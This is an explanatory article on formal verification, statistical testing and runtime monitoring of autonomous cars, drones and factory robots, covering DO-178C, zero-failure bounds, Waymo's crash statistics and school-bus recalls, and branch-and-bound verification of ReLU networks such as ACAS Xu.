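# Formal verification and monitoring of AI-enabled cars, drones and factory machines

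## Why systems with learned components are hard to assure

Formal verification and monitoring are two ways of showing that a computer-controlled machine obeys a safety rule. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, completed before the machine goes into service, that a model of the machine obeys the rule in every case the model covers. Monitoring uses a second program, run alongside the control program, to read the machine's measurements as they arrive and report whether the rule still holds. Engineers developed both techniques for hand-written software. Cars, drones and factory machines increasingly depend on neural networks, which are long lists of numbers ("weights") that a training program adjusts until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. A part that gets its behaviour from training data instead of written rules is called a learned component.

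Safety engineering assumes that each piece of software has a written specification and that reviewers can check the code against it. For a learned component, most of that specification doesn't exist. For example, nobody has written a definition of "pedestrian" that would settle whether a given camera image contains one. Anyone arguing or judging whether a machine with such a component is safe therefore needs other kinds of evidence, and some idea of how strong each kind is.

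### One turn of the control cycle

Nearly every autonomous machine repeats the same loop, often many times a second. It reads its sensors, works out what is around it (perception), estimates what those things will do next (prediction), chooses a path (planning) and sends commands to its motors, brakes or steering. Errors carry over from stage to stage. If perception misses a cyclist, the planner chooses a path as if the lane were empty. The car's movement then changes what its cameras pick up next.

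The robotaxi company Waymo describes its version of the loop in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) feed a network that outputs the objects around the car, along with strings of numbers in a format learned during training. A second network, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, examines the camera images for situations that need more reasoning, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Waymo (2026) found that models of this kind are too slow for real-time control, so the first network handles quick reactions. A third network takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Perception, prediction and planning are therefore all learned. A separate layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+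 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says this layer tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws, but also calls it "AI-based", so it is unclear how much of the layer could be verified by ordinary means.

Engineers call a design modular when separate components handle the stages and pass results along, and end-to-end when one network goes from sensor data to a trajectory or driving commands. Tesla is the usual example of an end-to-end design. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that training corrections flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as Teslarati reported. But in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how they divide it up; Waymo trains its three networks together. For a safety assessor, it matters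 more which intermediate results can be inspected. An engineer who knows what was in a scene can check whether Waymo's first network listed it, but a single network from pixels to steering produces no such list to check. *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (Nikkei Business, 2026) reports that NVIDIA sells carmakers both designs together, with a safety-certified perception and planning stack running beside an end-to-end one and an arbitration layer choosing between their trajectories.

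An inspection drone can work with much less learning. *Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV* (Riss, Krátký and colleagues, 2026) describes one that photographs the insulators on a power-line tower without a prior map of it. A small network draws boxes around insulators in the camera image. Conventional geometric software then groups the lidar points inside each box and fits a line through them to estimate the insulator's position. The mean error was about 16 centimetres in a real flight. A conventional planner computes the path to the next photograph and tests it against a safety region around the tower. The drone needs little prediction because towers don't move. If the network mistakes a steel strut for an insulator, the drone may take a useless photograph. The path test still applies because it uses the tower's maximum height and width, which must be correct, rather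 than the network's output.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that beat three human world champions. One neural network detects the race gates. A second, with only three layers of 64 neurons, converts the drone's estimated position and motion directly into motor commands 500 times a second. The drone came only third in a race against other drones because it has no collision avoidance.

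Some of the newest factory designs use one network for nearly the whole control loop. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) adapted a general-purpose robot model to pick a transparent accessory bag from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package at a Siemens plant in Erlangen. The network takes images from cameras on the robot's wrists and above the work-cell and produces arm movements. After training on 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in total, its success rate still fell short of what the team had hoped. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot grabbed several bags at once. More broadly, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) scored 324 robot models on 149 industrial criteria in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, and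 even the best met only a fraction of them.

### How engineers assure ordinary software

Commercial aviation has one of the strictest written methods for assuring software, a guidance document called DO-178C. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) outlines the process. Engineers write requirements for the software, refine them into a design and then into code, and keep records that trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to code and a test. Reviewers check each step. According to *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), the requirements must be accurate, consistent, verifiable, compatible with the target computer and traceable to the requirements of the whole system, and the algorithms must be accurate.

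Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The required coverage depends on how bad a failure would be. At Level C, every statement must run at least once, and at Level B, every decision must come out both true and false. At Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if the code issues a warning when another aircraft is close and descending, one pair of tests must show that changing only whether the aircraft is close changes the outcome, and another pair must show the same for whether it is descending. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

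DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to the finished software. It rests on the argument that developers who specify, trace, review and test software as thoroughly as the standard requires leave few dangerous errors behind.

### Where a neural network breaks the method

*Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) gives three reasons why networks are hard to analyse: their size, the lack of formal specifications and their sensitivity to small changes in the environment. The lack of a specification is the first obstacle. An engineer can write "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but the difficulty is in defining "pedestrian". The requirement doesn't specify whether the word covers a child whose legs show under a parked van, or a life-size figure on a poster. In practice, a set of labelled images takes the place of a definition,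 and the network also learns from the labelling mistakes.

Tracing requirements to the running program also fails, because there is no design document between them to link to. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) puts it, the source code is the training process and the weights. Once training stops, a typical perception network gives the same output for the same image, apart from small rounding differences, so the paper's claim that networks break this assumption seems too strong. But it is hard to decide whether the output is correct without a written rule to check it against. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has conceded much of this in a research plan, where it calls low-level tracing and repeatable testing "not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies". Yet the first principle in the FAA's roadmap for AI safety is to work within existing aviation safety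 requirements. These two positions are compatible only if someone finds new ways to meet those requirements.

Line-by-line review is impractical for driving networks because they have too many parameters. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a network with 68 million parameters, which is small by current standards. At one second per parameter, a reviewer working without sleep would need a little over two years to check it. The version of Nvidia's driving model that goes into cars has about two billion parameters and would take 63 years. The reviewer would also have nothing to check each parameter against, since no requirement mentions it.

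Coverage fails in a less obvious way, because it becomes too easy. A typical network runs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test photograph executes practically all of its code. The engineers get a perfect score and learn nothing. What they would need to cover is the space of possible inputs, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite test set can do that. (Its own remedy is to run the network on every point of a grid of inputs, which is practical when the inputs are a handful of numbers and hopeless for a camera image.)

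Testers of ordinary software cannot try every possible input, so they group inputs that the program should handle in the same way. If a braking rule has one threshold at 30 metres, a few tests on either side of it show how the rule behaves at all other distances. Testers cannot rely on this method for a neural network, because small changes in the input can change its output. A network may recognise a pedestrian in one image and miss the same person in the next, after a shift in light that a human wouldn't notice, so a passed test is weak evidence even about very similar inputs.

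Updates to learned components are hard to assure because retraining can change the whole network. When programmers fix a fault in one module of a conventional system, they retest that module and whatever depends on it. Zhu and colleagues retrained their full network after their last round of data collection, so an assessor can't assume that any part of it stayed the same. Training several modules together has the same effect, so even Waymo's readable division into three networks doesn't confine an update to one of them. Each release of a learned system is therefore a new system, even if it stays fixed in service. The FAA calls such systems "learned" AI and usefully distinguishes them from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service and may weaken its original safety profile, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

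### What counts as evidence

A few terms recur in all of this work, and the table illustrates them with an imaginary drone that must stay at least five metres from the tower it inspects. This rule is precise enough to be a specification because a program can decide whether the drone obeys it. An instruction like "fly carefully" is too vague for a program to check.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
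| Verification | Checking that the system meets its requirements | Engineers confirm that the planner rejects paths closer than five metres |
| Validation | Checking that the system meets its users' needs | Inspectors confirm that a photograph from five metres shows a cracked insulator |
| Operating domain | The conditions for which engineers designed the system | Daylight, light wind, towers of known size |
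| Distribution shift | A difference between conditions in operation and those in the training or calibration data | The network learned from summer photographs and meets frost |
| Statistical testing | Running the system and inferring its failure rate from the failures observed | Two breaches in 1,000 flights suggest a rate near 0.2% |
| Formal verification | Proving that a model of the system satisfies a property for every input or behaviour it covers | A proof that no tower size or wind in the model brings the drone within five metres |
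| Monitor | A program that reads the measurements during operation and reports whether the specification holds, is violated or is undecided | A program on board reads the lidar distance and reports any value under five metres |

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?").

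Real operating domains do not have clear boundaries. In its X10 drone manual, Skydio (2024) tells operators to take care around still water, mirrors, thin branches and utility lines, and warns that poor light can impair obstacle avoidance. Companies also change the boundaries after deployment. Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways after some entered construction zones (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Distribution shift can happen even well inside the boundaries. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) describes power-line drones that encounter weather, lighting and motion blur absent from their training images, with no principled way to tell whether their vision is still reliable.

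Evidence about such a machine can come from tests or proofs before release, or from checks during operation. Tests measure how often the system fails in conditions like those the testers tried. They need no model of how the network works, and they exercise the real software. However, their results may not hold if operating conditions differ from the test conditions. Bahnam and colleagues flew their racing drone both in simulation and in the hall. The simulator predicted lap times closely but crash rates less well, because it left out the vision errors behind some of the real crashes.

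A proof can show that a rule never fails in any case covered by a model of the machine, which no number of tests can show when the possible inputs are endless. But the proof applies only to the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. It is also hard to prove anything about large networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that a proved property of a network is useful in practice only if someone connects it to what the whole vehicle has to do. For example, a proof that small changes in brightness never alter the label a network gives an image doesn't show that the label is correct.

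Checks during operation have the narrowest scope, since they test only whether the rule holds on the current drive or flight. A monitor can check a component that nobody can prove correct, because it doesn't need information about how the network reached its output. However, it can prevent a violation only if a backup controller can take over in time. It also depends on accurate inputs. If a monitor gets its list of pedestrians from the network that missed one, it will report no problem.

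### What "safe enough" means

The three sectors define their safety targets quite differently. Carmakers and robotaxi companies mostly use a qualitative standard. Waymo, for example, releases a new version of its driving software once it has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. Companies usually accompany this judgement with a statistical comparison to human drivers. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. Even when the average is excellent, a particular fault, such as driving into roadworks, can remain unacceptable.

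Factories tend to treat task performance and safety separately. Zhu and colleagues required 70% success at packing bags before moving to the next round of data collection, which is a reasonable milestone for that task but would be far too low as a safety target. Safety depends on separate functions, such as an emergency stop or a sensor that halts the arm when a person steps in. The machinery standard ISO 13849 grades these functions by their probability of dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in a million at performance level d, a level common for industrial robots.

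Passenger aviation has the most demanding safety target. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Testing alone could hardly demonstrate such a low rate, so developers of conventional software follow the DO-178C process instead. Much of that process can't be used for a learned component, although the target is the same. A small inspection drone over open country doesn't have to meet this target, since far fewer people are at risk.

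## Calculating how much testing a safety claim needs

The rarer a failure is claimed to be, the longer a system must run without one before testing can support the claim. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and it is the same for miles, flights and hours on a production line.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a car fails in any given mile. If p is the same for every mile and one mile has no influence on the next, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p that is almost exactly e^(−pn). Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

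e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 3 and therefore p ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, but they cannot claim a lower figure at that confidence level. If the rate were higher, fewer than one test of that length in twenty would end without a failure. For the imaginary drone that must stay five metres from a tower, 1,000 flights without a breach support the claim that it would breach the limit on fewer than about 0.3% of flights. The 95% means that the method would mislead testers at most about one time in twenty if they used it repeatedly, not that this drone has a 95% chance of meeting the bound.

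The factor of 3 applies to a test with no failures at 95% confidence. It rises to 4.6 if the required confidence is 99%. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| A drone breaks its distance rule on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights | 3,000 flights |
| A car causes fewer than 77 injuries per 100 million miles (US roads, 2013) | 3.9 million miles |
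| A factory safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | 3 million hours (342 years for one machine) |
| A car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US roads, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years for one aircraft) |

A manufacturer running 1,000 identical machines around the clock could collect the three million hours in about four months. Even 10,000 machines would have to run that way for 34 years to meet the aviation target.

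Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), made this argument about ordinary flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, ten times stricter than the figure in the table. At that rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They also examined two ways to avoid this wait. Extrapolating from the falling rate at which programmers find bugs doesn't shorten the test enough. Building two versions of the software and multiplying their failure rates works only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do takes as much testing as before. Testing alone is still not a feasible way to establish the aviation target.

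### The calculation for cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* did the same calculation for road deaths in 2016. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and would have to do it without a single death.

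Kalra and Paddock then dropped the assumption of perfect driving. If the cars kill people at some rate, testers have to estimate it from the deaths they observe, and the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the imagined fleet about 400 years. Safer cars would need even more testing because deaths would be rarer.

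Some of their assumptions favored the developers. They treated the human death rate as exactly known and counted every test mile equally. Their benchmark covered all US roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and so lengthen the test. They also noted that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. Using that level would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million, but few people would accept it as proof that a car is no deadlier than a human driver.

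Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. But by their own figures, a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the simplest claim about injuries.

### What 271 million driverless miles support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It gathered those miles after releasing the cars, while passengers, cyclists and other drivers were sharing the road with them. The mileage can therefore confirm or undermine the decision to release the cars, which Waymo made on other grounds.

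Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method behind Waymo's comparison in a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles. They divide the number of crashes that Waymo must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, by the miles driven. For the human benchmark, they use police crash reports and traffic volumes from the same counties, restricted to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. They then weight the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ greatly within a city. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%).

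Waymo applies the same method to its later data. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crash outcome, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
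| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because it rests on about three crashes. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so the claim about serious injuries is well supported. More human data would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small count.

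The reduction also varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused, and a robotaxi can do little to stop someone from driving into it while it waits at a light.

Deaths are much harder to assess. If nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the zero-failure bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate of 1.09 from 2013. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It does include deaths in the serious-injury category, so that data contains between zero and about three fatal crashes. The count leaves out cases for which Waymo couldn't get a police report in time. With one fatal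 crash, the upper bound would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, and with three it would be 2.9. The mileage alone therefore can't rule out a death rate well above the human one.

Showing that a rate is below a benchmark takes less data than measuring it precisely, so Waymo could show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers in fewer miles than the billions Kalra and Paddock suggest. Suppose Waymo's true rate is a fifth of the human rate. Over about 580 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 6.3 deaths and Waymo's cars about 1.3. If Waymo's cars caused two or fewer, that would show an improvement with 95% confidence, and the chance of that result would be about 87%. If Waymo were only slightly safer than human drivers, it would need far more miles.

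A driving system with 95% fewer serious crashes will probably also have fewer deaths, since both usually result from violent collisions. But it could have a rare fault that kills without first producing a string of injuries. Counting only serious injuries would make such a system look much safer than it was, which is partly why Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together.

### Changing software, roads and benchmarks

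The formula assumes that every mile is drawn from the same distribution, which fits poorly when developers keep changing the system. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that researchers have long grouped different versions of safety technology and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. The pooled data give a fair estimate of how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but they are much weaker evidence about the latest release, which may contain a new fault.

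A strict tester would restart the count with each release. Waymo widely deployed one release in mid-September 2025 and replaced it in November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so that release covered roughly 17 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. Human drivers would have had between three and four serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so even a record of none would have shown only a slight improvement. A developer who retrains the network every couple of months cannot collect enough crash data on the current version unless the fleet is enormous.

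Roads and weather change too. Waymo's current cities get little snow, so neither side of the comparison includes much winter driving. The company excludes freeways from its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Its record in Phoenix can support an argument about safety in a similar city, but the record isn't enough by itself, and more miles in Phoenix wouldn't provide evidence about driving on ice.

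The choice of human benchmark strongly affects the result. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo also raises the human injury figures because NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Those comparisons may understate its advantage, because human crashes probably go unreported more often than Waymo's.

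The comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance data offer a partial check. In a study of 25 million miles that Waymo conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Vehicle age alone therefore explains little of the difference.

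### Ways to need fewer miles

Simulation is the obvious substitute for road testing. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths that no fleet could have gathered quickly on the road. However, the researchers could only replay crashes that humans had caused. Software that doesn't drink or speed will avoid many of these, and replaying them can't reveal mistakes that no human would make. A simulator may also leave out the problems that cause real crashes, as happened with the vision errors behind some of the racing drone's crashes.

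Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so testers can save time by simulating only the dangerous scenes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in every 100,000 miles. A tester simulates 10,000 of these scenes, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20. Multiplying the two frequencies gives two collisions per 100 million miles from this cause. Ordinary driving would take a billion miles to produce 10,000 such scenes. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. They deliberately choose rare events, then reduce the weight of each result to match how often the event happens on the road.

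In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated cars around the vehicle under test to make hostile manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash. By weighting the results to correct for how rare such manoeuvres are in normal traffic, they could estimate crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than by simulating normal traffic. However, any error in the weights carries over into the estimate. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the tester assumed, the true rate of the resulting collisions is twice the estimate. The estimate also leaves out crashes in any kind of scene missing from the simulator, however dangerous that scene is.

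A third approach is to use what engineers already know. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates it as the car drives more miles. Suppose the assessor considers only two possibilities, that the car's death rate equals the rate for human drivers or that it is a fifth of that rate. If the two seem equally likely at the start, the assessor needs 338 million miles without a death to be 95% sure of the lower rate. An assessor who starts out 80% sure of the lower rate, perhaps from simulation and design reviews, needs 179 million, and one who starts out 95% sure needs none.

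In the last case, the saving comes entirely from the prior. This is a weakness of the approach, because people can disagree about the prior for a new kind of system and have no data to settle the matter. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an assessor who starts with almost no information should expect, after any period without failure, only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. That falls far short of supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Bayesian methods are still a sensible way to combine road miles with other evidence if the developer states the prior openly and an assessor can see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

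### Robotaxis and school buses

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus while students were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

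NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. It had only this one incident on file, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that there had very probably been others.

Most of the known cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses were in Austin, where the school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses. By 24 November the district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, and the head of NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025), in *School Bus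 Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In the release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the update. The difficulty with retesting a learned system one part at a time is that a change to one part can alter the effect of another.

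Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which was a formal notice of the software update it had already installed. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The Austin district's lawyers wrote on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since 5 November, although some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director says in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). By mid-January the total in Austin was 24. By the zero-failure bound, even if the cars had stopped correctly 300 times in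 those four hours, Waymo could have claimed only that they failed in fewer than one encounter in a hundred, and only for encounters like the ones in the parking lot.

At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigation is continuing. Correcting the prediction software could not have prevented this violation, because the car accepted a person's wrong answer.

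On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to find out whether the correction had been adequate and why incidents had continued. The main reason it gives is that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the cars. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Opening it doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the violation rate could still have fallen steeply. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year has passed since the fix, and the fleet now drives more miles each week. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the fix. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, vehicle by vehicle, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The public notice of the new query contains neither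 the number of encounters nor the total number of incidents.

Waymo's reply has the same gap. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it has "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or a police officer recorded it.

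Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and the Austin district's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's cars may well pass stopped buses less often than people do. But unlike one driver's error, a software fault is present in every car that runs the release, and it can keep causing the same violation until someone finds and removes it.

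Almost none of this appears in Waymo's crash statistics. Through June 2026, its cars drove 21 million miles in Austin without a serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had three or four over the same distance. The crash record and the school bus record are both accurate. Crash statistics average the harm from all driving, and encounters with school buses are too small a part of that driving to change the average unless a child is hit.

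Other recalls have also involved specific situations where the overall record gave no reason to suspect a problem. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It issued another recall in June over freeway construction zones. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Like the school-bus rule, an instruction to stay stopped until an officer waves the car on applies to each encounter separately, so a single breach shows that the car doesn't always obey it. Millions of uneventful miles in other situations are no evidence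 that the car always follows this instruction.

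## Proving properties of the neural network before deployment

To prove a property of a neural network, an engineer first writes it as a condition that, for every input in a given set, the output must lie in an allowed set. A program called a verifier then tries to find either a proof of the condition or a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

For a network that gives turn commands to an aircraft, the input set might contain every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the allowed outputs would be the commands to turn. Conditions for image networks are harder to write. Engineers usually start from one labelled photograph and include every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. The network must give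 all these images the same label, a property called local robustness.

A verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Soundness matters most for a safety argument because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one only leaves some true properties unproved.

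### Bounding and splitting

Most networks in this field are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network with two such units is enough to show how a verifier works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

One of the two terms is always zero and the other is the size of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. A verifier has to calculate bounds on y. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes the range of possible values through the network one operation at a time. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], and adding the two ranges gives [0, 2]. This range is sound, because it contains every value y can take, but it is too wide for the verifier to prove, for example, that y stays below 1.5.

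The interval method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. When x lies in [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is always 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. When x lies in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is always 0, and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every case, so the verifier has proved the rule. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

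Better bounds can reduce the need to split. The verifier can bound each ReLU by a straight line in terms of x instead of a range of numbers. On this interval, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and the result is exactly 1, without any splitting. In a deeper network, however, the small gaps between the straight lines and the true curves add up from layer to layer, and the verifier eventually has to split.

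Splitting can require a lot of computation. Each ReLU unit has two modes. It either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes the mode of every unit, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. In practice, a good bound often rules out a huge number of combinations at once. Narrow input sets also help, because most units then stay in one mode throughout.

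These shortcuts are not guaranteed to work. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so there is no known method whose running time always grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that shows why the problem is hard. Its designer turned 100 logic puzzles into networks so that an input breaks the rule exactly when it solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which computer scientists have been trying to do for decades.

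### The aircraft networks that started the field

Much of the early work on verifiers used one set of networks, an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Bak and Tran (2022) describe its history in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The system's designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a very large table. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

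Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five commands (a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn), and the system chooses the command with the lowest score. The previous command and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

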